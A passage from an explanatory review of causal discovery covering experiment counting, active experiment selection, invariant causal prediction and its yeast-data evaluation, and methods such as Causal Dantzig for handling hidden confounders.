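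For any pair of variables, randomising one shows whether it directly affects the other. If neither is randomised, the data show whether the two are adjacent in the causal graph, but not always which way the arrow points. Randomising both in the same experiment reveals nothing about their relationship, because it cuts any arrow between them. To determine the relationship, it is enough to randomise one variable in one experiment and neither in another, or to randomise each in a separate experiment.

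A simple way to choose which variables to randomise is to number them in binary. The first experiment randomises those whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables' numbers differ in some digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them but not the other. Eight variables need three such experiments, plus a round of passive observation to find which variables are adjacent.

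Limits on how many variables one can randomise at once quickly raise the number of experiments needed. For 1,024 variables and at most 16 randomised per experiment, the formula of Eberhardt and colleagues gives 191 experiments, compared with 11 if there is no limit.

The worst case is a graph in which every pair of variables is adjacent and the experimenter keeps picking the variable that all the remaining ones cause. Prior knowledge, such as the order of events in time, can reduce the number of experiments needed. The results assume no hidden confounders, feedback loops or sample selection. They also assume faithfulness and perfect knowledge of which variables are independent in each experiment. Such knowledge would take unlimited data. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that with hidden confounders, N single-variable experiments, or 2·log2(N) experiments on several variables at once, would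 still be enough.

In theory, soft interventions need even fewer experiments. Eberhardt and Scheines show that one experiment is enough if it applies independent soft interventions to many variables at once, since these don't cut any arrows and so don't interfere with each other. In the running example, we could add one random amount to the rainfall each day and another to the gauge reading. If Y correlates with the first amount but not the second, X1 is a cause and X2 is not. But with many variables, the method needs more independence tests, and the tests condition on more variables at a time, so it needs larger samples. It also assumes there are no hidden confounders.

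**Finding the parents of one target** can take far fewer experiments, because we don't need to know how the other variables affect each other. If we randomise everything except Y, independently and in a single experiment, Y can depend only on its parents. This works even with hidden confounders, barring coincidences like Eberhardt's. In the running example, Y would correlate with X1 but not with X2. In practice, we can rarely randomise every candidate.

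If we can set only one variable at a time, observational data help. After any set of experiments, the arrows whose direction is still unknown form separate clusters, and an experiment in one cluster doesn't help orient arrows in the others. *Meek Separators and Their Applications in Targeted Causal Discovery* (2023) uses this to prove that orienting a chosen set of arrows takes at least as many interventions as there are clusters containing at least one of them. The unknown arrows at Y are all in the same cluster because they share Y, so this lower bound is one intervention, and intervening on Y achieves it.

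If we can't intervene on Y, we can instead set each neighbour whose arrow is still unknown, so the number of experiments depends on the number of neighbours and not on N. In the line of 100 variables, Y has at most two neighbours, so two experiments are always enough. These reductions depend on starting from the right equivalence class, which is hard to find with limited data.

### Choosing the next experiment

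In *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020) choose experiments to find the parents of one target, Y, without first estimating the equivalence class. Their method repeatedly runs invariant causal prediction (ICP), which tests, for every set of variables, whether the distribution of Y given that set is the same in all experiments. ICP then keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes.

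The running example shows why the choice of experiment matters. If we first change the rainfall, the sets that pass are {X1} and {X1, X2}. Both contain X1, so ICP identifies it after one experiment. If we first change the gauge, the empty set and {X1} pass. They have no variable in common, so ICP identifies nothing. Gamella and Heinze-Deml prove that after a direct intervention on a parent, every invariant set contains that parent, under conditions that rule out coincidences. It therefore helps to intervene on parents, but we have to guess which variables they are.

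Three rules can narrow the choice of which variable to intervene on. The first restricts experiments to the estimated Markov blanket of Y. The second permanently drops a variable if changing it had no detectable effect on the distribution of Y, since it is then not an ancestor of Y. The third skips any variable that appears in fewer than half of the sets that currently pass the invariance test, because every ancestor of Y appears in at least half of the invariant sets. The method then picks at random among the remaining variables.

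In simulations with 12 variables and strong interventions, the rule that drops variables with no effect did best overall. The Markov blanket rule started well but often got stuck because the estimated blanket left out some parents, so the method never experimented on them. Choosing variables at random was reliable but slow, taking almost 50 experiments to come close to finding all the parents. With perfect data, one experiment on each variable would have been enough, so most of these experiments were needed because of noise, which the counting theorems ignore.

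ICP's benefit is that it controls false positives. In these simulations, the probability of returning any variable that is not a parent stayed below the chosen limit of 1%. Gamella and Heinze-Deml also compared their method with ABCD, a Bayesian method that picks experiments using a probability distribution over graphs. ABCD was more accurate in the first few rounds, but it still returned some false parents after 50 rounds. ICP often returned no parents at first and then improved steadily. I expect false parents to be a bigger problem than missing ones for a predictor used under distribution shift, though a missing parent can also break invariance. ICP's main drawback is computational, since the number of sets to test can double with each added variable.

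In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) train a language model to propose experiments. ACE starts with the correct graph and uses experiments only to estimate the equations, so it does not search for parents. But they do test whether a system can learn to choose better experiments than a fixed rule would.

At each step, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, proposes four interventions, such as setting X2 to 1.3. Its prompt lists the graph, the current error in each variable's equation and the most recent interventions. ACE tries each proposal on a copy of its current estimates, using data from the true system, and scores it mainly by how much the error falls. It then carries out the best proposal and trains the language model to prefer it to the worst one. This training method, direct preference optimisation, uses only the ranking of the two proposals. That suits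 the problem because the gains from an experiment shrink about 500-fold as the estimates improve, while the ranking of proposals stays fairly stable.

Cooper and Velasquez measure the total squared error over all the equations:

| Test | ACE | Bayesian design | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 variables, median error | 0.61 | 1.99 | 2.21 |
| 30 variables, lowest error during training | 1.95 | not run | 5.80 |
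| 30 variables, error at the end | 4.13 | not run | 5.85 |

On the five-variable test, ACE directed 99.8% of its interventions at the two parents of a collider whose equation was hard to learn. In a simulated chain of three coupled oscillators, the outer two move together without affecting each other directly. ACE directed 62% of its interventions at the middle oscillator, and holding it in place breaks the spurious correlation between the outer two. ACE's error in estimating the couplings was 0.042, compared with 0.245 when interventions were chosen at random.

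The 30-variable result is less reliable than the threefold gain in lowest error suggests. It comes from three training runs, and by the end the average advantage was only 1.4-fold, with large differences between runs.

The comparison also counts only the interventions ACE carries out, not the data it draws from the true system to score all four proposals. The Bayesian method instead scores its candidates by simulating them with its own estimates. Cooper and Velasquez point out that ACE needs these extra trials only during training, and that random proposals scored in the same way had an error of 2.10 on the five-variable test. The extra trials alone therefore don't explain the gain, but in a laboratory each one would be another experiment to pay for.

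## How do data from several environments identify the causes?

When records come from two hospitals, or from one hospital in two different years, often nobody knows exactly what changed. Peters and colleagues designed invariant causal prediction (ICP) in 2015 with such data in mind. Its users must know which environment each observation came from, but not how the environments differ. ICP rules out sets of variables that fail the invariance test, because such a set cannot be the full set of Y's parents as long as Y's own mechanism stays the same.

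### The method

The linear version of ICP assumes that some set of variables, S*, satisfies the following equation in every environment:

```
Y = constant + weighted sum of the variables in S* + noise
```

The constant, the weights and the noise distribution must be the same in every environment, and the noise must be independent of the variables in S*. The distribution of those variables may change in any way. This assumption isn't stated in causal terms, but Y's parents satisfy it as long as no environment changes Y's equation and no hidden confounder links the noise to the parents.

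ICP then takes three steps:

1. For every subset of the candidate variables, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that the subset is invariant. This means that regressing Y on it gives the same coefficients in every environment, with residuals that have the same distribution and are independent of the subset.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
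3. Return the variables that all of these subsets have in common.

The third step is needed because several subsets may pass, and the data do not show which of them is the set of parents.

In the running example, rainfall (X1) raises the river (Y), which moves the gauge reading (X2). Let environment A be the baseline, in which every noise variance is 1. Environment B has more variable weather, so the variance of X1 is 4. Environment C has a cruder gauge, whose noise has variance 4. With two candidate variables there are four subsets to test. The table gives the best linear prediction of Y from each subset, followed by the variance of the residual:

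| Subset | A (baseline) | B (rainfall more variable) | C (cruder gauge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0; 2 | 0; 5 | 0; 2 |
| {X1} | X1; 1 | X1; 1 | X1; 1 |
| {X2} | 0.67·X2; 0.67 | 0.83·X2; 0.83 | 0.33·X2; 1.33 |
| {X1, X2} | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2; 0.5 | 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2; 0.5 | 0.8·X1 + 0.2·X2; 0.8 |

Suppose we have unlimited data from A and B. The empty set fails because the variance of the river's height rises from 2 to 5. {X2} fails because its coefficient rises. When the river varies more, the same gauge noise matters less, so the best prediction puts more weight on the reading. {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass, so ICP correctly returns X1.

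With A and C, only the empty set and {X1} pass, so ICP returns no variables. It still rules out X2 as a parent, since no subset containing X2 passes. But ICP cannot determine whether rain affects the river. In one of the rival models from earlier, Y has no parents and causes both X1 and X2. That model fits A and C as well as the true one does, with the gauge's noise variance rising from 1 to 4 in both models. An empty result therefore does not mean that Y has no causes among the candidates.

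With all three environments, only {X1} passes. In general, adding environments can only rule out invariant sets, so with unlimited data ICP keeps the causes it already returned and may return more.

### The guarantee

Peters and colleagues prove that the variables ICP returns all belong to S* with probability at least 1 − α. S* is invariant by assumption, so a valid test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever that happens, S* is one of the sets in the intersection, and the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*. In symbols:

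P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ P(test accepts S*) ≥ 1 − α

With 20 candidate variables there are over a million subsets, and many of the tests may give the wrong answer. ICP needs no correction for multiple testing, because only a mistake about S* can bring in a false cause. Wrongly accepting another set can only remove variables from the output, and wrongly rejecting one can only add variables that belong to S*. The proof also doesn't assume faithfulness.

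However, the guarantee only limits the risk of including false causes, so a procedure that always returned no variables would also satisfy it. How many of the true causes ICP finds depends on the environments and on the power of the test.

ICP also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients. It computes an interval for each accepted set and takes the union, which contains the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α. With environments A and B, X1 has a coefficient of 1 in one accepted set and 0.5 in the other, so the union includes values near both. Adding environment C eliminates the second set and leaves only values near the true coefficient of 1.

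### Testing a set for invariance

Peters and colleagues propose two tests. For each environment, Method I fits a regression to the data from all the others and uses it to predict Y in that environment. If the prediction errors are larger than chance would explain, it rejects the set. Method II fits a single regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the rest. It is faster and extends easily to logistic and nonlinear regression, but is approximate because it ignores the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients.

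The set {X2} in environments A and B shows how the methods differ. Under Method I, the regression from A predicts Y as 0.67·X2. Its residual variance is 0.67 in A and 1 in B, a ratio of 1.5. Under Method II, the pooled regression has a coefficient of 0.78, a compromise between the two environments, and its residual variances are 0.70 in A and 0.85 in B, a ratio of 1.2. By a rough calculation, rejecting {X2} four times out of five at the 5% level takes about 200 observations per environment with Method I and about 1,200 with Method II. If the test fails to detect the difference, ICP also accepts {X2} alongside {X1} and {X1, X2}, and returns the empty set.

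Both tests compare only coefficients, means and variances. Suppose that in a second environment a random factor multiplies each day's rainfall but leaves its overall variance at 1. The distribution of river heights changes shape, but its mean and variance stay the same, so neither test can reject the empty set.

More flexible tests can instead reject the true set of parents too often. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, measured how often several nonlinear tests wrongly rejected it in simulations where the correct rate was 5%. On data from linear models, one plausible design rejected the true set 49% of the time and another every time. Patel's preferred design had error rates of 6% to 9% across three kinds of model. Interventions push the environments into different regions of the data, and a test that does not fully adjust for this can reject the true parents even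 when Y responds to them in the same way in every environment. Strong interventions are the most informative in theory, but they can also make this error more likely. The guarantee holds only if the test accepts the true parents as often as it should.

### Which changes between environments are informative?

Changes to the causes of Y and changes to its effects rule out different sets. Gamella and Heinze-Deml prove that if no environment intervenes on an ancestor of Y, the empty set stays invariant, so ICP returns nothing. Intervening on a child of Y rules out every set that contains that child or any of its descendants (again barring coincidences). Environment C, for example, rules out X2 but gives no evidence that X1 is a cause.

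Changing an indirect cause may not be enough for ICP to identify a direct one. Suppose that cloud cover affects the river only through rain, and that two environments differ only in how variable the cloud cover is. The empty set fails, since the river's variance changes too. But {cloud cover} passes, because cloud cover has the same effect on rain in both environments, and rain has the same effect on the river. {X1} also passes. The two sets have no variable in common, so ICP again returns nothing, although the empty set's failure correctly shows that something affecting the river changed.

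Patel describes exactly which sets are invariant when the environments are informative enough. There are two conditions:

- **Parent activation:** every set that leaves out at least one parent fails in some pair of environments.
- **Descendant activation:** every set that includes a descendant of Y fails in some pair of environments.

If both hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all of Y's parents and none of its descendants. The set of parents is then the smallest invariant set, but usually not the only one. In the running example, comparing A with B gives parent activation and comparing A with C gives descendant activation, so both conditions hold. The set {X1, cloud cover} is also invariant, because cloud cover adds no information about the river once we know the rainfall.

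Parent activation can fail even when every parent changes. For example, once a river has spilled over its banks, extra rain barely raises its level, Y. In Patel's simulations of a similar saturating mechanism, a procedure that intersects the accepted sets returned almost no variables, which is safer than returning false causes.

Returning the smallest accepted set instead of the intersection would also give the parents with unlimited data. With limited data it is riskier, because one small set accepted by mistake can become the answer. In simulations with 1,000 candidate variables and 2,000 samples, the smallest-set rule returned an average of 0.62 false causes, and the intersection returned none. But with 1,000 samples, the intersection returned an average of 0.38 false causes, because the test sometimes rejected the true parents. Each average comes from only eight runs.

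### When does ICP find every parent?

For linear Gaussian models without hidden variables, Peters and colleagues prove that unlimited data reveal all of Y's parents in any of three situations:

- For each variable except Y, there is an environment in which someone sets that variable alone, to a value other than its usual mean.
- For each variable except Y, there is an environment that shifts that variable's noise alone or changes its scale.
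- There is only one environment besides the baseline, and in it separate random factors multiply the noise of every variable except Y.

The third situation needs the fewest environments and is perhaps the most realistic when an intervention has many side effects. The random factors must vary from one observation to the next.

The earlier example of dam operators who offset the rain exactly shows why the first condition excludes interventions that set a variable to its usual mean. The release is R ← −X1 + NR and the river's height is Y ← X1 + R + NY, where X1 is the rainfall and X1, NR and NY each have variance 1. Y normally has mean 0 and variance 2. If we set the rainfall to its mean of 0, Y becomes NR + NY, and if we set the release to 0 instead, Y becomes X1 + NY. Y has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes and ICP returns no causes, even though we intervened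 on each parent separately.

The three conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. Another theorem shows that a single intervention can reveal all the parents if it acts on the "youngest" one, meaning a parent that does not affect any of the others. To illustrate this, suppose the operators offset only half of the rain:

```
R ← −X1/2 + NR
Y ← X1 + R + NY
```

The release is the youngest parent, because rain affects it and it does not affect rain. Now compare normal conditions with an environment in which someone fixes the release at 1:

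| Subset | Normal conditions | Release fixed at 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Mean of Y is 0 | Mean of Y is 1 | Fails |
| {X1} | Coefficient of X1 is 0.5 | Coefficient of X1 is 1 | Fails |
| {R} | Predicts Y = 0.6 when R = 1 | Mean of Y is 1 | Fails |
| {X1, R} | Y = X1 + R + noise | Y = X1 + R + noise | Passes |

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) returns both parents, rainfall (X1) and release (R), although the intervention changed only the release. Because the operators no longer offset the rain, the coefficient of X1 changes when the regression omits R, so {X1} fails the invariance test. If someone fixes the rainfall at 1 instead, the operators still respond to rain as usual. Both {X1} and {X1, R} then pass, and ICP misses the release because it keeps only the variables that appear in every passing set.

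The theorem assumes that every other parent directly affects the youngest one, and that the coefficients are not finely tuned. We don't need to know which variable is the youngest parent, or even which variable the intervention changed. But the assumption about the graph is restrictive. For example, if rainfall and snowmelt feed the river independently, changing the snowmelt identifies only snowmelt as a cause.

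### Splitting observational data

Observational data from one source form a single environment, from which ICP cannot identify any causes. Peters and colleagues show that we can sometimes create several environments by splitting the data on a variable that Y does not affect, such as one whose value was set before Y's. This preserves ICP's guarantee because, once we know Y's parents, such a variable gives no further information about Y. The variable can itself be a parent of Y, though they expect this to reduce the method's power.

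In the running example, we could divide days into those with above-average and below-average rainfall. The sets {X1} and {X1, X2} pass, while the empty set and {X2} fail, so ICP returns X1. This relies on our assumption that the river does not affect the rain. Observational data alone still cannot distinguish the three rival models.

If that assumption is wrong, the method can return a false cause. Suppose we split the days by whether the gauge reading (X2) is above or below average. The distribution of Y given X2 is the same in both groups because we used X2 to form them. {X2} and {X1, X2} therefore pass, but {X1} fails because the river is higher for any given rainfall on days with high readings. ICP would then return the gauge reading as a cause of the river's height.

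Peters and colleagues tried the approach on data about 4,739 pupils from roughly 1,100 US high schools. The target was whether a pupil earned a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether the nearest four-year college was more than 10 miles away, the median distance. Of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed. Only two variables had 90% confidence intervals that excluded zero. A higher test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely.

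Both findings are plausible, but nobody can check them by experiment. For the split to be valid, a pupil's degree must not affect the distance to a college, but that alone is not enough. For instance, families that value education might choose to live near a college, and their attitude would then be a hidden confounder.

### Simulations

Peters and colleagues compared ICP with other methods on linear Gaussian models with 5 to 40 variables. They drew 100 combinations of settings at random and generated 1,000 data sets for each. Every data set had 100 to 500 observations from a baseline environment and 100 to 500 from one with interventions. ICP's input included which environment each observation came from but not which variables had changed.

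ICP returned a false parent at most about 5% of the time, the limit Peters and colleagues chose, and often less. The other methods, which included ordinary regression, LiNGAM (which relies on non-Gaussian noise), and two methods that search for the best-fitting causal graph, each had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. The interventions sometimes acted on the target itself, which violates ICP's assumption, so its low error rate is somewhat better than the theorem guarantees.

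The ranking changes if we count how often each method recovered exactly the right parents. LiNGAM did best in 54 of the 100 settings and ICP in 23. A graph search that knew which variables had changed did best in 14, and one that ignored the interventions did best in 3. LiNGAM's success is surprising because the noise in each environment was Gaussian, but pooling Gaussian data with different variances produces a non-Gaussian mixture, which LiNGAM can apparently use. No theorem justifies applying it this way. ICP therefore makes most sense when including a false cause is worse than missing a true one.

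### The yeast experiment

The best-known test on real data uses activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes. Peters and colleagues had 160 observations of ordinary yeast and 1,479 of strains that each had a different gene deleted. They treated each group as one environment and looked for the causes of each gene's activity in turn.

To test the predictions on data not used to make them, they divided the deletions into three groups. When they asked whether gene X affects gene Y, they left out the group that contained the deletion of X. They then counted a prediction as correct if deleting X put Y's activity in the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of randomly chosen pairs meet this criterion. It does not distinguish direct from indirect effects, so it is easier to meet than the goal of ICP, which is to find parents.

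There were too many genes to test every subset, so Peters and colleagues first used a standard prediction method to select ten candidates for each target, then limited ICP to sets of at most three. They also discarded any target for which no set fitted well, since a poor fit suggests nonlinear effects or hidden variables.

Method II produced eight checkable predictions, and six were correct. Two methods based on causal graphs each got two of their top eight predictions right, and simple correlation got one or two. If Method II's eight predictions were independent guesses, the chance of getting at least six right would be about 1 in 70,000.

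The results depended on the details of the procedure. The table shows the number of correct predictions for two ways of selecting candidates (boosting and the lasso) and two cutoffs for an acceptable fit:

| Selection and cutoff | Method II | Method I |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, strict | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Lasso, strict | 5 of 8 | 1 of 1 |
| Boosting, lenient | 9 of 21 | 6 of 7 |
| Lasso, lenient | 8 of 17 | 3 of 4 |

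Every version did much better than chance. With Method II, the lenient cutoff gave more predictions, but a smaller proportion of them were correct, which suggests that discarding badly fitting models removes false causes. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) summarises a later analysis of the yeast data, in which all of ICP's first five predictions and seven of its first nine were correct.

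Long and Ha (2021), in *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models*, argue that this success is misleading. The biologists who produced the data deleted genes they already thought were likely to regulate others, rather than choosing genes at random. Suppose a method predicts, from a correlation between two genes, that each affects the other. If the biologists deleted only the likely regulator, their data can confirm the correct prediction but include no experiment that tests the false one.

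ICP's rankings show this pattern. When Long and Ha repeated the analysis, eight of the top ten checkable predictions were correct, but the data included a deletion of the predicted effect gene for only one of the ten pairs. ICP often ranked the reverse prediction highly too, and the reverse of its top pair came third among tens of millions of possible pairs. When Long and Ha scored only pairs in which both genes had been deleted, all the methods did much worse. ICP came last, behind the lasso, which is not designed to separate causes from effects.

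Another possible problem is that deleting a gene may sometimes damage the one next to it. Yeast genes have systematic names that number them along each arm of a chromosome, and seven of the eight correct predictions pair a gene with an immediate or very close neighbour (YJL141C and YJL142C, for example). An effect caused by such damage would be real, but it would tell us little about how genes regulate each other.

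Long and Ha also simulated data with the same structure as the yeast experiment, using linear models without hidden confounders, which should suit ICP. ICP usually returned no causes because the evidence was too weak. In those cases, they ordered the lasso-selected variables at random for the comparison, so ICP's score was close to that of guessing among those variables. This shows that ICP has little power on such data, but not that it breaks its guarantee.

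Two newer methods replace ICP's tests with Bayesian estimates of which variables are invariant. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reports high precision and moderate recall on the yeast data. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) reports results for ten target genes that broadly agree with earlier validated effects, though its method returns nothing for some targets. Both rely on the available deletions for validation, so the objection about missing reverse deletions seems to apply to them too. The yeast results show that invariance-based methods can find pairs of related genes, but the results are weak evidence that these methods get the direction right.

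### Finding the whole graph from three environments

ICP looks only for the parents of one target. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that a baseline environment and two others can be enough to identify the entire causal graph, however many variables it has. The equations can be nonlinear and the noise can have almost any smooth distribution.

The theorem assumes that the graph has no feedback loops, hidden common causes or selection effects, and that a form of faithfulness holds. The noise terms must be recoverable from the observed variables. The equations must be the same in every environment, but the distribution of every noise term must change, and these changes must not make any environment redundant.

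The proof works by finding the variables that have no effects, removing one, and repeating. It uses the slope of the log-density, which measures how quickly an observation becomes more or less likely as one variable increases. For each variable, we take the difference in slope between the baseline and each of the other two environments, then divide one difference by the other. If a variable has no effects, this ratio depends only on that variable's noise, so it is independent of all the other variables.

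For example, take only rainfall and the river, with Y ← X1 + NY:

| Environment | Variance of X1 | Variance of NY |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 |
| First | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 |

For Y, the differences in slope are −NY/2 and −3NY/4, so their ratio is 2/3 whatever the rainfall. For X1, the ratio is (3·X1 − 2·NY)/(2·X1 − 3·NY), which is not independent of Y. The river therefore has no effects, and the arrow runs from rainfall to the river. This works even though the model is linear and Gaussian, where observational data from one environment are not enough to determine the direction.

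ICP would fail on these environments because it requires the distribution of Y's noise to stay the same. Here the variance of the residual given X1 goes from 1 to 2 to 4, so ICP rejects {X1}. Environments A, B and C from earlier suit ICP but do not meet the new theorem's conditions, because the river's noise never changes. Someone choosing between the two approaches therefore has to know whether the target's noise changes between environments. Montagna and Locatello show that one can detect from the data when some noise terms stay fixed, but they leave open how much of the graph one can still identify in that case.

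Montagna and Locatello tested an algorithm based on the proof on synthetic data with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 observations per environment. The estimated causal order got about 10% of the arrows backwards with 3 variables and 30% with 20, compared with about 50% for a random order. Using five or seven environments instead of three made no clear difference, as the theorem suggests. The four rival methods did no better than chance, but they were designed for observational data from a single source, so the comparison was not a demanding one. They describe the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory and have not yet tried it on real data.

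## What if some causes are unobserved or the target's own mechanism changes?

ICP's guarantee depends on the true parents passing the invariance test. They can fail it if one of them is missing from the data, or if an environment changes how the target responds to its causes.

### How a hidden cause breaks invariance

Take the earlier case of unmeasured snowmelt (H), with Y ← X1 + H + NY. The mechanism fixes the distribution of Y given both rainfall and snowmelt. The data show only the distribution of Y given rainfall, which is an average over the possible amounts of snowmelt:

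p_e(Y | X1) = Σ_h p(Y | X1, H = h) · p_e(H = h | X1)

The label e marks the environment, and the sum becomes an integral if H is continuous. The first factor doesn't depend on e because the mechanism is the same in every environment. The second factor can differ between environments, and Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, point out that this alone can change the average. Christiansen and Peters (2018), in *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference*, give the simplest case, in which the mean of H changes. If snowmelt averages 0 in a normal spring and 2 in a warm one, the expected height of the river on a day with X1 = 1 rises from 1 to 3.

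The average can change even if H keeps the same distribution. Let H now stand for the storms from an earlier example, which affect both the rainfall and the river:

```
X1 ← H + NX
Y  ← X1 + H + NY
```

Every noise variance is 1 in the first year. In the second year, the variance of NX rises to 3, so heavy rain is weaker evidence of a storm:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected H given X1 | 0.5·X1 | 0.25·X1 |
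| Best prediction of Y from X1 | 1.5·X1 | 1.25·X1 |
| Variance of the residual | 1.5 | 1.75 |

One unit of rain raises the river by one unit in both years, yet {X1} fails the test. Borriero and colleagues give a general formula for the regression bias in this kind of linear model. If H affects X1 with coefficient a and Y with coefficient b, regression overstates the causal effect by a·b·Var(H) / (a²·Var(H) + Var(NX)). This bias changes whenever the variance of NX changes.

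Some hidden causes are harmless. If snowmelt is independent of rainfall and has the same distribution in every environment, it only adds to the noise term for the river. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP's assumption still holds in such cases.

### What ICP returns

In the warm-spring example, every subset of X1 and X2 fails, because the river is higher in the warm spring than any of the four regressions from a normal spring predicts. ICP then returns no variables. Christiansen and Peters note that this happens in many cases with hidden causes. The failure is safe because ICP doesn't wrongly identify any variable as a cause of the river's rise.

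ICP can also return an indirect cause in place of a direct one. Add cloud cover (C) to the storm example, so that X1 ← C + H + NX, and let the two environments differ only in the variance of C, which is 1 in one and 4 in the other:

| Subset | Prediction when Var(C) = 1 | Prediction when Var(C) = 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 (residual variance 7) | 0 (residual variance 10) | Fails |
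| {X1} | 1.33·X1 | 1.17·X1 | Fails |
| {C} | C | C | Passes |
| {C, X1} | 1.5·X1 − 0.5·C | 1.5·X1 − 0.5·C | Passes |

Only cloud cover is in both sets that pass, so ICP returns cloud cover and leaves out rain. Peters and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, hidden variables can lead ICP to return indirect causes of the target but not its effects, such as the gauge reading.

This error is still misleading, because the output looks like a correct one. Cloud cover's true direct effect is 0, but its coefficients in the accepted sets are 1 and −0.5, so with enough data the confidence intervals exclude 0. A predictor that used cloud cover as a direct cause of the river would also become inaccurate as soon as the same amount of cloud brought a different amount of rain.

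### Environments as instruments

Economists have long dealt with hidden confounders by using an instrument, a variable that affects X1, affects Y only through X1, and is unrelated to the confounder. Suppose someone seeds the clouds in the second year, which adds 2 to the average rainfall. If the average height of the river also rises by 2, the effect of rain is 2/2 = 1, regardless of how storms affect rainfall and river height. Regression within either year would give 1.5.

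Peters and colleagues extend ICP by using the environment as the instrument. With hidden confounding, the residual depends on the predictors even for the true parents, so the extension drops ICP's requirement that the residual be independent of the predictors. A set of predictors passes if, for some choice of coefficients, Y minus the weighted sum of those predictors has the same distribution in every environment. The limit on false causes still holds if the environment is unrelated to the hidden variables and affects Y only through the predictors.

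This test can use changes that a comparison of averages would miss. In the storm example without clouds, average rainfall is 0 in both years, so the ratio of the changes in the averages is 0/0. But the variance of Y − b·X1 changes by 2·(1 − b)² between the years, and this change is zero only if b = 1. The empty set, which corresponds to b = 0, therefore fails the test, and the method returns X1 with the correct coefficient. A single pair of environments can be enough for many predictors, whereas the classic method needs at least one instrument for each. The model also allows feedback from the target to the predictors.

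The main drawback is the amount of computation. Regression no longer gives the right coefficients, so a general version of the method has to try a grid of coefficient values for each set of predictors, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

### Causal Dantzig

*Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) avoids this search by assuming more about how the environments differ. It requires each environment to add a shift to the predictors' noise while leaving all the equations unchanged. The shift may be constant or random, but it must be uncorrelated with the original noise and must not act on Y.

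Under these assumptions, confounding contributes the same amount to the covariance of X1 and Y in every environment, so it disappears when we subtract one environment from another. In the storm example, the average of X1·Y is 3 in the first year and 5 in the second, and the average of X1² is 2 and 4. The estimate is

(5 − 3) / (4 − 2) = 1

which is the true effect. With several predictors, the same formula uses matrices: the estimator multiplies the change in the predictors' products with Y by the inverse of the change in their products with each other. It resembles least squares, but with differences between environments in place of the usual averages.

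Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated data with a hidden confounder, drawing 1,000 observations from each of two environments. One of the three predictors caused Y, with a coefficient of 1, and the other two were effects of Y. The estimated coefficients were 1.00 for the cause, and −0.04 and 0.03 for the effects.

We can identify all the coefficients only if each predictor, including any that turns out to be an effect, is shifted directly in at least one environment. Suppose we add the gauge reading X2 to the storm example, but only the rainfall noise changes. Any two coefficients for X1 and X2 that add up to 1 then satisfy the equations, so we can't tell whether rain or the gauge drives the river. If the gauge's noise also changes, the only solution is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2.

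The formula also needs the shift to be additive. Suppose the second environment is a randomised experiment that sets rainfall with a variance of 5. Randomising removes the link between storms and rain, so the confounding no longer cancels. The formula then gives (5 − 3) / (5 − 2) = 2/3, although the experiment's data alone would give the correct answer, 1.

Causal Dantzig tolerates measurement error in the predictors if the error has the same distribution in every environment. It also tolerates measurement error in Y, even if that error varies between environments. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) uses the same condition as Causal Dantzig to extend a different search method to hidden confounders. The method's score is zero only if the average product of the residual with each predictor is the same in every environment.

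### Hidden causes with only a few states

Both approaches need the hidden cause to keep the same distribution, at least as far as it affects Y, so they would not help with the warm spring. Christiansen and Peters allow the hidden cause to change but require it to have only a few values.

Some such limit is necessary because an unrestricted hidden variable could take a different value for every observation and explain any pattern in the data. Every set of predictors, including the empty one, would then pass, so the intersection would always be empty.

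Suppose a sluice gate is either open or closed, and nobody records which. One unit of rain raises the river by 1 if the gate is closed and by 0.5 if it is open. If the gate is open on 20% of days in one year and 60% in the next, regardless of the rain, the regression coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and ICP rejects {X1}. But the data in both years come from the same two lines, mixed in different proportions.

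The method fits such a mixture in each environment, accepts a set of predictors if the confidence regions for the lines overlap, and takes the intersection of the accepted sets, as ICP does. The limit on false causes holds for large samples if the relationship in each hidden state is linear with Gaussian noise and the user chooses the right number of states, usually two. The fitting also assumes that the hidden state is independent of the predictors, though simulations by Christiansen and Peters suggest that violations do little harm.

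### Working with the observed variables alone

Borriero and colleagues' result about missing intermediate variables does not cover hidden confounding, but they also consider models that leave out a confounder. In these models, the observed parents satisfy weak invariance but not ordinary invariance, and finding them requires instruments. Weak invariance requires the target's equation and noise distribution to stay the same but lets the noise depend on the parents.

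Their simulation had two target variables, eight observed candidates and five hidden variables, two of which were confounders. With 1,000 observations, the test that allowed for confounding found exactly the right parents in 92% of 50 runs, compared with 18% for the ordinary test. However, the procedure picks the best-fitting set among those that pass instead of taking their intersection, so ICP's proven limit on false causes does not apply to it.

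They also analysed measurements of 11 signalling molecules in cells. For the pair P38 and Erk, the ordinary test selected Jnk, PKC and Akt as parents. When they treated Jnk as unobserved, PKC and Akt failed the ordinary test but passed the test for weak invariance with four other molecules as instruments. The theory predicts this result if Jnk is a confounder. The result is weaker evidence that the parents are correct, because they chose the instruments using an existing map of the network, and passing a test only means that the data did not contradict the set.

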